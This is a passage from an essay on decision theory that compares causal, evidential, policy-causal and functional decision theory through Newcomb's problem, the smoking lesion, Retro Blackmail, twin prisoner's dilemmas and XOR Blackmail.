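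It may be hard to tell whether the agent's algorithm affected a background fact. Taking a philosophy course could turn someone into a two-boxer, but people who already think like two-boxers might also be more likely to take the course. Suppose the predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone who took the course and one box for everyone else. If having a one-boxing algorithm makes a person half a percentage point less likely to enrol, Δ is 0.005 and the one-boxing algorithm is worth $4,000 more than a two-boxing one. An algorithm that a person acquires in childhood can affect many more of the facts in a profile than one acquired yesterday.

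### Knowing too much about the profile

A participant can also know so much about the predictor's method that EDT and CDT no longer conflict. Neal takes an example from Viger and colleagues, who seem to be making fun of the participant in it. She says that the predictor, Cassandra, asked only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates scoff at anybody who takes one box. She takes both and wins $1,000. Neal points out that she could work out beforehand that her opaque box was empty, so leaving the clear box behind would have gained her nothing.

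The advertised accuracy applies to people who do not know their category. Knowing one's category does not always change EDT's recommendation. In one example, Neal considers a predictor that uses two categories and has 70% overall accuracy, and he assumes that participants start with no idea how common one-boxing is in either category. If the categories are equally large, each participant should still expect a correct forecast with probability 70%. If one category contains 80% of the population, its members should expect a correct forecast with probability 71.7%, and members of the smaller category with probability 63.1%. EDT still recommends taking one box at all of these probabilities.

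Private knowledge is harder to deal with. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes while facing them may doubt that a predictor could have anticipated it from a profile. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret, but Neal accepts that no method is guaranteed to work. His argument only requires that such a predictor be easy to imagine.

### Why the profile gives no reason to take one box

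Neal defends two-boxing against a profiler by starting from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the person should smoke. He then changes the story so that everybody has the same desires and beliefs, and the lesion affects which decision rule people use. A smoker in this version feels no urge that would reveal the lesion in advance, so the act itself is evidence of cancer. Neal thinks the person should still smoke, because smoking doesn't affect whether they have the lesion.

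Neal's next example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and some of these differences influence how people choose between the boxes. The predictor is right 80% of the time and may be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores, but participants do not know which. Neal argues that anybody who learned exactly how these facts connected their choice to the prediction would take both boxes. Because this holds whatever they would learn, he concludes that they should take both boxes without learning it. He suspects that people feel drawn to one box because there are too many possible connections to picture clearly.

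Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, objects to this kind of argument. An agent's act is evidence about what is in the box before the agent learns the details, but not afterwards. In his view, these are different problems, and the right act in one need not be right in the other. He says that assuming only the causal facts matter is assuming that EDT is false.

Ahmed is right that the argument will not move a committed follower of EDT. It has more force against someone who prefers one box because they want the better algorithm. In the Norwegian and Italian town, a person who changed their algorithm would still have the same church, library card and bowling scores. Unless those facts depend on the algorithm, the person would gain nothing by becoming a one-boxer.

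### Predictors that have to simulate the agent

Better statistics can raise a profiler's accuracy, but Neal doubts they could bring it to something like 99.99%. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He thinks a predictor could forecast those choices only by scanning the person's brain in detail and simulating what they would think in the room with the boxes.

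Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious and have the same thoughts as the person, so someone thinking about the boxes could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation. Choosing one box costs them $1,000 if they are the real person, but if they are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.

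Suppose that the chooser gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to have the money in either case. CDT then values one box above both by

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this sum. An EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence of what its counterpart will choose, so it puts the advantage at $999,000 times the accuracy, or about twice as much when the simulation is nearly perfect. Both theories recommend taking one box.

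The even odds are not essential. One box is better by CDT whenever the chooser's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. The agent does not need to set ALGORITHM for this result, because the simulation's own act causes the prediction:

SIMULATED ACT → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations and predicts the majority result, the agent can earn more on average by randomising. With three simulations, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.983%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

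The argument depends on the simulation caring about the real person's winnings. If it cared only about itself, CDT would again recommend both boxes, though Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a being that doesn't know whether it is the simulation to be so indifferent. Someone who rejects functionalism may also object that a simulation has no experiences, so anyone who is conscious knows they are the real person. Neal would then treat the simulation like a profile and take both boxes. He also admits that the chooser's doubt about which one they are may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, since participants are supposed to know their situation. Finally, quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, although a good enough copy might still be possible.

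In Neal's two kinds of case, the choice of node makes no difference. With a profiler whose evidence comes from before the algorithm, setting ACT and setting ALGORITHM both favour taking two boxes. With a conscious simulation, setting either node favours taking one. Neal finds it hard to say whether there are intermediate cases, such as a detailed but unconscious model of a person. A brain scan that revealed somebody's algorithm without reproducing their thoughts would be such a case. The forecast would depend on the algorithm, but the person in front of the boxes would know they were not a simulation. Setting ALGORITHM would then favour taking one box, while setting ACT would favour taking both.

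## What the algorithm node stands for, and whether the agent controls it

A predictor counts as a scanner only if its forecast is an effect of the agent's algorithm. To apply that test to a particular agent, we have to say which physical thing the algorithm is and when it came into existence, because it can only influence forecasts made after that. Advising an agent to set its algorithm makes sense only if the agent has some control over it, and two-boxers deny that it does.

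### The earliest implementation

Barnett proposes that ALGORITHM stand for the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, whether in a file on a disk or in a few lines on a napkin, as long as the running program derives from it. For a person, it is some collection of neurons.

The word "earliest" matters because an algorithm often exists in several places. Suppose a programmer sketches a program on a napkin, types it into a file and loads the file into a robot. A predictor reads the file before the robot faces the boxes:

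NAPKIN → FILE → ROBOT'S MEMORY → ACT

FILE → PREDICTION

Changing the robot's memory doesn't change the forecast, but changing the napkin changes both the forecast and the act. If the ALGORITHM node stands for the napkin, the forecast is an effect of the algorithm no matter which of the three the predictor reads.

The same reasoning could extend beyond the napkin. If the universe is deterministic, its earliest state already fixes which boxes the agent will take, and somebody who knew enough could work out the agent's algorithm from it. Barnett credits the philosopher Hilary Greaves with pointing out that ALGORITHM might then have to stand for the early universe.

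Letting the agent set the state of the early universe would ruin PCDT. It would then give EDT's figures in every problem, since nothing causes the early universe and the agent's act always follows from it. For example, the early universe is a cause of the potassium deficiency that gives Cheryl migraines and a taste for bananas, as it is of everything. Suppose she sets it to "some state that leads to my eating the banana", without changing the relative probabilities of those states. Her chance of a migraine is then 65%, just as if she had conditioned on eating the banana, so she doesn't eat it. Setting a cause that comes too late is also a problem for a one-boxer, because the last nerve signals before the hand moves come after the prediction and so can't affect it.

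| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem, with a scanner | Cheryl's banana |
|---|---|---|
| State of the early universe | One box | Leave it |
| Earliest system that implements the algorithm | One box | Eat it |
| Last nerve signals before the act | Both boxes | Eat it |

Barnett wants the answers in the middle row, but needs a reason to stop there besides preferring those answers. The reason is that the early universe neither implements nor represents the agent's decision procedure, even if one could infer the procedure from it. On David Chalmers's 1994 account, a physical system implements a computation if the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Nothing in the early universe corresponds to the steps by which the agent compares taking one box with taking two.

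A napkin doesn't carry out those steps either, so it has to count as a representation. A representation must then also be causally linked to the agent. Otherwise, if a predictor accurately described an agent before anyone had built it, that description would be the earliest representation of the agent's algorithm, and the agent would be setting the forecast directly.

The proposal is harder to apply to people. Suppose a predictor examines a newborn and forecasts, with 99% accuracy, how the child's genes and upbringing will make it choose thirty years later. If a newborn's brain doesn't yet implement any way of choosing between boxes, ALGORITHM comes into existence after the forecast, and setting it favours taking both boxes by $1,000. But one could also say that the newborn's brain already implements the algorithm, with thirty years of experience as its input. Setting ALGORITHM would then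 favour taking one box, even though the predictor's method and record are the same.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) raises the more basic difficulty that an accurate enough model of the world contains transistors or neurons, with no single part labelled as the agent's act. It is therefore hard to draw a boundary around the parts that make up ACT. Soares and Fallenstein's own theory also has to separate an algorithm from the physical process that runs it. Barnett avoids that second task by making ALGORITHM a physical system, but still has to say where that system ends.

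### Is the gene part of the algorithm?

The smoking lesion shows how much depends on that boundary. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give it the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Suppose also that half of all people have the lesion, that they all smoke, and that nobody else does. Setting ALGORITHM then gives:

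| Where one draws the boundary | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is a cause of the algorithm | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| The lesion is part of the algorithm | $11,000 | $990,000 |

In the first row, the intervention cuts the arrow from the lesion to the algorithm. In the second, setting a non-smoking algorithm also sets the lesion to absent, so the agent gives up the harmless pleasure of smoking in order not to have the lesion.

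Barnett thinks the first row is right, because the lesion only influences the algorithm, but admits in a footnote that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". This is a serious concession because PCDT is supposed to take one box without giving up harmless cigarettes, and anyone free to move the line can get either answer about the cigarettes.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares use for another purpose suggests a way to place the algorithm node. A CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to take one box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would readily accept the first and refuse the second, because committing to take one box affects the prediction, while committing not to smoke does not affect the lesion.

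So we can imagine replacing the agent's way of choosing and ask what else would have to change. Yudkowsky and Soares put the lesion in an artery, which a new way of choosing would not repair, so that lesion is outside the algorithm. A lesion in the brain tissue that makes the decision is harder to place. If the diseased cells themselves make the person choose cigarettes, then a person with a different algorithm would not have those cells, or any cancer that spreads from them. The case would then resemble Spohn's variant, in which the desire to smoke itself causes the cancer. Refusing the cigarette would look much less silly in that case.

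The replacement test makes the line less arbitrary, but applying it requires medical details that the usual story leaves out, as well as similar details about predictors. A predictor that examines the cells that make the decision is a scanner, and one that measures the skull around them is a profiler, even if both are right 99% of the time.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that causal reasoning can fail even for an agent that chooses among whole policies. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher can release a computer virus that would cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent $150 million each. The agent can deactivate the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. Events happen in this order:

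1. Somebody writes the agent's original source code.
2. The researcher obtains a copy of that code.
3. The agent, which knows the situation, may modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay.
4. The researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from the original code, allowing for the chance to self-modify, and releases the virus or doesn't.
5. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

At step 3 a CDT agent gives the release some probability p. It treats p as fixed, because its present act has no effect on the copy that the researcher already holds. In millions of dollars, the two options are worth:

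- modify itself, and refuse if blackmailed: −150p
- stay as it is, and pay if blackmailed: −100p

The agent therefore doesn't modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if it is certain the virus will be released, it would pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the modification, since losing $149 million in total is still better than losing $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the agent's original code, and so releases the virus.

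A CDT agent sees no benefit in modifying itself even before step 2, because this researcher reads its original code regardless of any later changes. If a CDT agent instead expects a predictor to read its current code, it will modify itself before the predictor reads it.

Soares and Fallenstein then consider a version of CDT that picks the best policy without first taking into account that the virus is out. This version refuses to pay a blackmailer who reads its current code. They claim that it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because a causal calculation made at any time from the agent's creation onwards treats the researcher's copy as independent of the agent.

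Barnett replies that this puts the node in the wrong place. The earliest system that implements the agent's procedure is the original code, which is a cause of both the forecast and the act:

ORIGINAL CODE → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

ORIGINAL CODE → CURRENT PROGRAM → ACT → PAYOFF

Setting CURRENT PROGRAM at step 3 gives the same figures as for the CDT agent. Setting ORIGINAL CODE to a refusing algorithm means the researcher never releases the virus, so the agent loses nothing. Setting it to a paying algorithm costs the agent $100 million. PCDT therefore recommends the modification, though an agent that would refuse anyway has little need for it.

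Refusing can be better even if the researcher is imperfect. If the researcher forecasts either kind of algorithm correctly with probability q, refusing is worth −150(1 − q) and paying is worth −100q, so refusing is better whenever q is above 0.6.

Barnett calls Soares and Fallenstein's picture incoherent because they assume that the original code reflects the agent's eventual choice, yet deny that an agent choosing its policy has any influence over that code. The charge is a little harsh, because somebody wrote the original code before the agent could choose anything. A calculation that starts from the agent's first moment therefore starts too late to include influence over the code, and Barnett's agent has to set something that was complete before it first ran. But PCDT already requires this in Newcomb's problem, where the algorithm existed before the agent saw the boxes, so anyone who accepts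 that requirement has no new reason to reject it for the original code.

Barnett's reply depends on the original code being what makes the agent refuse. Suppose the agent began as a CDT agent and a programmer unexpectedly installed PCDT after step 2. The earliest system that implements its present procedure is then the new program, which the researcher has never seen. Setting that program gives −150p for refusing and −100p for paying, so the agent pays.

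### Whether an agent can choose its algorithm

The most direct objection is that an agent is given its algorithm rather than choosing it, and then chooses acts in accordance with it. Barnett answers that an algorithm is a list that pairs each decision problem with an act. An agent free to choose its act in every problem is therefore free to choose the list, and choosing an act in one problem rules out every list that pairs that problem with a different act.

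That answer works for a list, but ALGORITHM has to be a physical system that the predictor could examine. An agent that takes one box makes it true that its list has "one box" for this problem, but it doesn't follow that the agent influences a file that somebody wrote last year. If it did follow, somebody whose gene made them smoke without fail could choose their gene by choosing whether to smoke, and Barnett denies that anyone can do that.

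Barnett can say that the agent is related to its code differently from how it is related to a gene. Running the code is how the agent weighs one box against two, and whatever the code returns is the agent's own choice. Barnett uses this difference to explain why the agent controls the original code but not the researcher who wrote it. The difference is a reason to attribute the code's output to the agent, but a two-boxer will say it is no reason to count the code's earlier effects, such as the forecast, among the results of choosing now.

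Yudkowsky and Soares favor one-boxing, but they too prefer not to speak of choosing a decision procedure. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis complain that Newcomb's problem punishes agents for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor that punished agents for following CDT would indeed be unfair, because CDT agents cannot help being CDT agents, but that the predictor in Newcomb's problem punishes only those who take both boxes. They argue that an agent has a say in what it does even if it has none in which procedure it has.

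They also reject a theory in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. Such an agent would work out how well it would do with each function on a list of rivals, then imitate the best. But the predictor has studied the function that makes this comparison, which is not on the list. To make the forecast match the act, the agent would have to imagine a predictor who studies one function and forecasts the behaviour of another.

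If the algorithm node stands for the agent's physical code, intervening on it means replacing the code before the predictor reads it. The predictor then reads the replacement, so the intervention affects the prediction through ordinary causation. The drawback is that the agent has to decide what to do based on how much an agent with different code would win.

Some philosophers doubt that an agent has anything to decide if determinism is true. J. L. Mackie, whom Neal cites, called the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the agent's character already determines the answer, though he softened this claim for cases where character does not rigidly determine it. If Mackie is right, his objection applies to choosing an act as much as to choosing an algorithm, so it gives no reason to prefer one node over the other.

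The other common complaint is that PCDT changes the question from what to do to what to be. Barnett replies that the theory still ranks acts, but this does not explain why an act should get its value from an algorithm. Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The two-boxer in *Why one-box?*, an online post sympathetic to one-boxing, agrees that rationality is about winning but distinguishes the best decision from the best theory to follow.

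Joyce makes the two-boxer's point that a CDT agent expecting an empty box wishes it had the options of an agent whose box is full, but those options aren't available to it.

Barnett thinks this is mistaken. A principle for choosing between these boxes applies to every such problem, so the agent is settling what kind of agent it is and has been. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor judges one-boxing by imagining that it takes one box and finds it empty, which never happens. Joyce's agent can agree, because it imagines the case only to isolate what its act contributes, just as someone can ask what would follow from an impossible coincidence. The two sides disagree about whether that is the right thing to isolate, and the observation that one-boxers never find an empty box doesn't settle it.

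PCDT also has an odd consequence for the idea of rewarding irrationality. If a predictor offers a large enough reward for some pattern of behaviour, PCDT counts that behaviour as rational. Barnett tests this on Derek Parfit's story of an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it wouldn't save the family, because they could still identify the robber's car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that threats no longer work on him.

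Parfit says that it is rational for the man to make himself irrational. Barnett says that what the man does under the drug is rational too, since it belongs to the best plan. But he still has to take the drug, because the robber can't read his algorithm. In the graph, ALGORITHM affects the robber's beliefs only through something the robber can see.

### How finely to divide the algorithms

Even if an agent can set its algorithm, we still have to decide when two algorithms count as different. Barnett groups together all algorithms that prescribe the same act, which is enough if the predictor responds only to the act. The grouping is too coarse if, as in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. Two agents can then take the same boxes and get very different amounts, and "the kind of agent that takes one box" doesn't distinguish between them.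 The grouping is also too coarse if some algorithms need so much computation that they overheat the machine, a complication that Soares and Fallenstein raise for causal models in general.

A finer division can specify too much. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the node ranges over all possible decision functions, each of which gives an answer to every problem. Christopher Meacham's theory, which Barnett discusses, likewise has the agent choose one strategy for all decision problems at once. If those include last year's problems, the agent is also choosing what it did last year.

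The gym membership case shows why this is dangerous. The membership gains the agent $50 if it preregistered last year and loses it $50 if it did not. Barnett uses the case against the principle that an agent should act as though it had made any commitment it would have been rational to make. Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with a very similar principle.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it preregistered. Signing up then has an expected value of −$40, but an agent that could set its algorithm to "preregister, then sign" would expect the full $50 and sign up anyway.

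Barnett prevents this by having the agent set only whether it signs. Barnett argues that an agent who is truly uncertain about a past act is treating that act as independent of the algorithm it controls.

However, uncertainty does not guarantee independence. If the agent's algorithm already existed last year, it may have influenced whether the agent preregistered. Suppose that 70% of agents with a signing algorithm preregistered, compared with 10% of those with a refusing algorithm, and that the agent thinks it equally likely to have either. It then has a 40% probability of having preregistered, so it is still quite unsure. Signing is worth −$10 if the agent sets ACT and $20 if it sets ALGORITHM. The agent that sets ALGORITHM signs up, partly because doing so raises the probability that it preregistered from 40% to 70%.

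Newcomb's problem shows that uncertainty can't be the test of what the agent controls. The agent there is uncertain about the forecast, which is also in the past, but PCDT lets the algorithm change it. PCDT doesn't let the agent set its preregistration in Barnett's version of the gym problem because the graph has no arrow from ALGORITHM to that earlier act. Whoever draws the graph has to justify leaving that arrow out, just as a one-boxer has to justify drawing the arrow from ALGORITHM to PREDICTION.

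## Copies of the agent: shared physical origin or shared logical output

An arrow out of ALGORITHM is hardest to justify when it leads to somebody else's act. The standard case is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, a second agent that reasons exactly as the first one does. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these winnings, and the twin faces the same table:

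| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four sums as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's act in place of the forecast. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same, because a predictor could make its forecast by building a replica of the agent and watching what the replica does.

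In the version by MacDermott and colleagues, the agent can see that the twin has identical source code. It knows that the code will compile (turn into a running program) in the same way for both of them, but it can find out what the program does only by making its own decision. The physical causes look like this:

SOURCE → ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

SOURCE → TWIN'S ALGORITHM → TWIN'S ACT → PAYOFF

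ALGORITHM here is the compiled program in the agent's own machine. Setting it removes the arrow from SOURCE and doesn't change the twin's program. Defecting then earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so an agent that sets ALGORITHM defects, just like an agent that sets ACT. The twin also defects, and each gets $1,000.

The alternative is to treat what the code does as a single variable, OUTPUT, which controls both machines:

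OUTPUT → ACT → PAYOFF

OUTPUT → TWIN'S ACT → PAYOFF

Setting OUTPUT means supposing that the code compiles differently, and in the same way, everywhere it occurs. Cooperating then yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000. If faults sometimes flip what the twin does, cooperating is still better as long as the twin's act matches OUTPUT more than 50.05% of the time.

OUTPUT is a logical node, which means it represents the output of a mathematical function rather than an event at some place and time. It has arrows to every physical system that computes or predicts that output.

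### Two students and a whiteboard

Barnett tries to justify cooperation between twins without using logical nodes. On Barnett's view, the usual description of the problem omits how the two agents came to have the same algorithm, and whether they should cooperate depends on that history.

Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard. Two graduate students, who never make mistakes, each build a machine that runs it. One machine is the agent and the other is its twin. Barnett takes ALGORITHM to be the earliest thing that implements or represents the agent's decision procedure, which in this case is the writing on the whiteboard:

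ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

ALGORITHM → TWIN'S ACT → PAYOFF

Setting ALGORITHM changes both acts, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. The graph has the same shape as the one with OUTPUT, but every arrow represents ordinary physical causation.

Now suppose the professor writes only an instruction to design an agent that uses one's favourite decision theory. The students don't talk to each other, and they happen to write the same program. The instruction on the whiteboard doesn't contain that program, so ALGORITHM is now one student's design:

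INSTRUCTION → ALGORITHM → ACT → PAYOFF

INSTRUCTION → TWIN'S ALGORITHM → TWIN'S ACT → PAYOFF

Setting ALGORITHM does not change the other student's design, so the agent defects to gain $1,000. Barnett treats the cases differently because the students could have had different favourites, whereas two perfect copies of one text could not have differed.

MacDermott and colleagues say that the causal theory that chooses among policies defects against a twin. Barnett's version of that theory cooperates if the two programs come from the same source code. They disagree only about which object to call ALGORITHM. MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the compiled program in one machine, while Barnett intervenes on the source code that both programs came from.

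An agent may not know how its twin came about. Let s be the probability that both programs derive from one text, and suppose that otherwise the students worked independently. If the agent weights the two graphs by their probabilities, cooperating is ahead by

1,000,000 × s − 1,000

The agent should cooperate if s is above one in a thousand, so it would need very good evidence of independent design before defecting.

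Still, the independent case is awkward for Barnett. Even if the agent has compared the two programs line by line and found no difference, it will defect because they were written independently. Barnett motivates cooperation by saying that whatever the agent does, its twin necessarily does too. Many people who find this convincing will think it applies to any two machines running the same program. For Barnett, it applies only if a shared physical origin keeps the programs the same when we suppose that the agent's algorithm is different.

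### The same sum on two calculators

Logical nodes entered this literature through a puzzle about arithmetic. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators from the same factory, one in Mongolia and the other on Neptune. Someone inspects both completely and confirms that each is about to multiply 678 by 987. They don't work out the answer, but a trustworthy source tells them it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

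The inspector should give each number a probability of 50% on each screen. The inspector should also be practically certain that the screens will agree. But the physical graph contains no reason for this:

CALCULATOR A ← FACTORY → CALCULATOR B

CALCULATOR A → SCREEN A

CALCULATOR B → SCREEN B

Once the inspector knows the state of both calculators, the Markov condition makes the screens independent. The chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 25%, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that nobody would pay ten cents for it.

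His solution is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen:

SCREEN A ← PRODUCT → SCREEN B

This is a common cause only in a loose sense, since numbers don't physically affect calculators. Yudkowsky says he makes no claim about whether computations exist apart from machines. The node represents uncertainty about a logical fact, and that uncertainty follows the same rules as uncertainty about a physical cause. An inspector who instantly knew every logical consequence of their existing knowledge would not need the node.

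Yudkowsky then proposes that an agent represent its own decision in the same way. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at seven, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Andy chooses at eight. Someone who knew Andy's exact state at seven but had not worked out what he would do would still expect the two choices to match. So the graph needs a node for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own.

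A two-boxer can accept that a causal graph may need a logical node. The calculator example shows that such a node can be necessary for predicting what will happen, and Yudkowsky says that including one does not commit anyone to his decision theory. An agent could put OUTPUT in its graph and still choose by setting ACT, which cuts the arrow from OUTPUT to ACT. Timeless decision theory adds the claim that the agent should choose by setting OUTPUT.

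Yudkowsky argues for this further step by saying that the causal decision theorist switches graphs. When watching other people play, the theorist infers what is in the box from what each player takes. On their own turn, the theorist drops the link between the choice and the box from the calculation. Yudkowsky thinks people should not treat themselves as special cases. Two-boxers reply that predicting and choosing are different tasks, just as someone reading a barometer should calculate differently from someone pushing down its mercury.

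### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the logical node and puts it into a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in 2017, and Soares and Ben Levinstein defended it in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). The agent chooses the act with the highest value according to:

value of a = E[PAYOFF | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for its graph. FDT(P, G), the node called OUTPUT above, is itself in G and represents what the formula returns when the agent applies it to P and G. This circularity is harmless because an agent can have a variable for its own output without knowing the variable's value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

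Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical statement and works out what the world would be like if the statement were true. Nobody has defined one, so they assume the agent is given a graph showing what depends on its output, and they use Pearl's do-operator on that graph.

For Newcomb's problem, the graph is:

OUTPUT → ACT → PAYOFF

OUTPUT → PREDICTION → PAYOFF

FDT's graph has the same shape as PCDT's and gives the same figures, so the agent takes one box. But it does not require the agent's algorithm to exist before the prediction, because a mathematical function does not come into existence at a particular time. A predictor could work out what the function returns before anyone had built an agent that computes it.

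Treating the algorithm as a mathematical function removes PCDT's difficulty about whether the smoking lesion belongs to the algorithm, because a diseased artery or brain cell cannot be part of a function. The lesion can still determine which function the agent computes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it makes people like cigarettes, so people with and without the lesion enter different preferences into the same formula. The graph then needs two output nodes, and LESION determines which of them controls the act.

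Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has the lesion but can't tell whether it does, so it gives the lesion some probability p. Setting its output to smoking leaves p and the risk of cancer unchanged and gains p × $1,000 on average, so the agent smokes. They think philosophers should stop using the story because it is so contrived, with people who don't know their own desires.

They prefer a case called XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter in exactly two situations:

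- there are no termites, and the homeowner would pay
- there are termites, and the homeowner would not pay

The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000. The homeowner has just received it.

Under EDT, the homeowner pays. Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites, for a loss of $1,000, and refusing means that there are, for a loss of $1,000,000. Self-knowledge helps in some versions of the smoking lesion problem, but not here, because even a homeowner who knows they will pay still calculates that refusing would mean that there are termites.

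FDT's graph has these arrows:

OUTPUT → PREDICTION → LETTER ← TERMITES

OUTPUT → ACT ← LETTER

ACT → PAYOFF ← TERMITES

TERMITES is not a descendant of OUTPUT, so setting OUTPUT cannot bring or remove termites. It changes only who gets letters. An FDT agent does not condition on having received the letter, so it compares what the two outputs cost overall. If 1% of houses have termites, the expected losses are:

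- pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The agent refuses. (If it set OUTPUT and then conditioned on the letter, it would pay, because the letter is a common effect of the forecast and the termites.)

A CDT agent also refuses, because its act does not affect the termites. But the two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says it would still have received the letter and would have been $1,000 poorer. If the house has termites, the infallible predictor would then have made a mistake. The FDT agent says the letter would never have come.

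The next table compares the methods. In the independent case, it assumes that the agent has checked that the programs are identical.

| Method | Twin copied from the same text | Twin designed independently | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on ACT (EDT) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Pay |
| Set ACT (CDT) | Defect | Defect | Refuse |
| Set ALGORITHM (PCDT) | Cooperate | Defect | Refuse |
| Set OUTPUT (FDT) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Refuse |

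Only FDT cooperates with both twins and also refuses the blackmailer.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

FDT gets these answers by having the agent suppose something logically impossible, which is a serious drawback. A mathematical function necessarily returns one output for a given input. If an agent's function returns "cooperate", then supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. FDT requires the agent to evaluate both outputs, so the agent always has to make at least one such supposition.

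In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, and Barnett uses this to argue against FDT. Suppose the function in fact returns act A, which is worth more than B. To evaluate B, the agent supposes that the function returns B. This contradicts the fact that the function returns A, so the agent can derive that B brings any sum, including more than A. FDT should then recommend B, contrary to the assumption that the function returns A.

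Barnett notes that this is a variant of the "five and ten" problem. An agent offered either $5 or $10 tries to prove how much money each choice would get it. If it proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, because "I take the $10" is then a false premise, and a false premise implies anything. It therefore takes the $5, as it proved it would.

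Barnett's argument relies on Barnett's own definition of dependence, under which anything that follows logically from an output depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares give no such definition, and their formula doesn't require the agent to prove anything. The agent changes OUTPUT, follows the arrows to see what else changes, and leaves everything else as it was. If the graph has no arrow from OUTPUT to TERMITES, the agent can't conclude that paying gets rid of termites, even when the supposition is contradictory. The do-operator therefore prevents the explosion, but Barnett's other question remains of how to decide what to hold fixed when supposing something impossible.

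Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a good theory of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reasoned comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial was presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because it only needs to know how a prediction of its act would differ if its function had a different output. People are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them.

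Mathematicians reasoning about an unproved conjecture are only a partial parallel to an FDT agent. They don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they can treat both answers as possible. Yudkowsky made this uncertainty a condition in 2010, when he wrote that one can reason coherently about a false theorem until one has seen the proof, and that an agent should never use a model with a visible inconsistency. But he and Soares expect an FDT agent to be nearly certain that it will take one box, since any FDT agent can work out that FDT agents do. The agent still has to calculate what would happen if its function returned "both", even though its choice is no longer an open question to it.

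Yudkowsky also objects that CDT requires agents to imagine something impossible. When Andy sets only his own act, he imagines that his computation returns one answer in his head and another in the simulation. This would be a contradiction if his brain and the simulator were both working properly, but a two-boxer need not assume that they are. Cutting the arrow into ACT means that something overrides the computation, as when a cosmic ray makes one of two calculators display the wrong product, which is extremely unlikely but doesn't violate arithmetic.

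The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies to the charge in a similar way in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. CDT holds fixed whatever does not causally depend on the act, but it does not require that the earlier conditions still lead to the original act, so it never has to combine conditions that determine one act with a different act. Supposing a different act may require a different past or a small miracle, but it does not require a false theorem to be true. The reply succeeds on this point, even if Yudkowsky is right that the imagined world is a strange guide to dealing with a perfect copy.

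### Finding out what depends on an output

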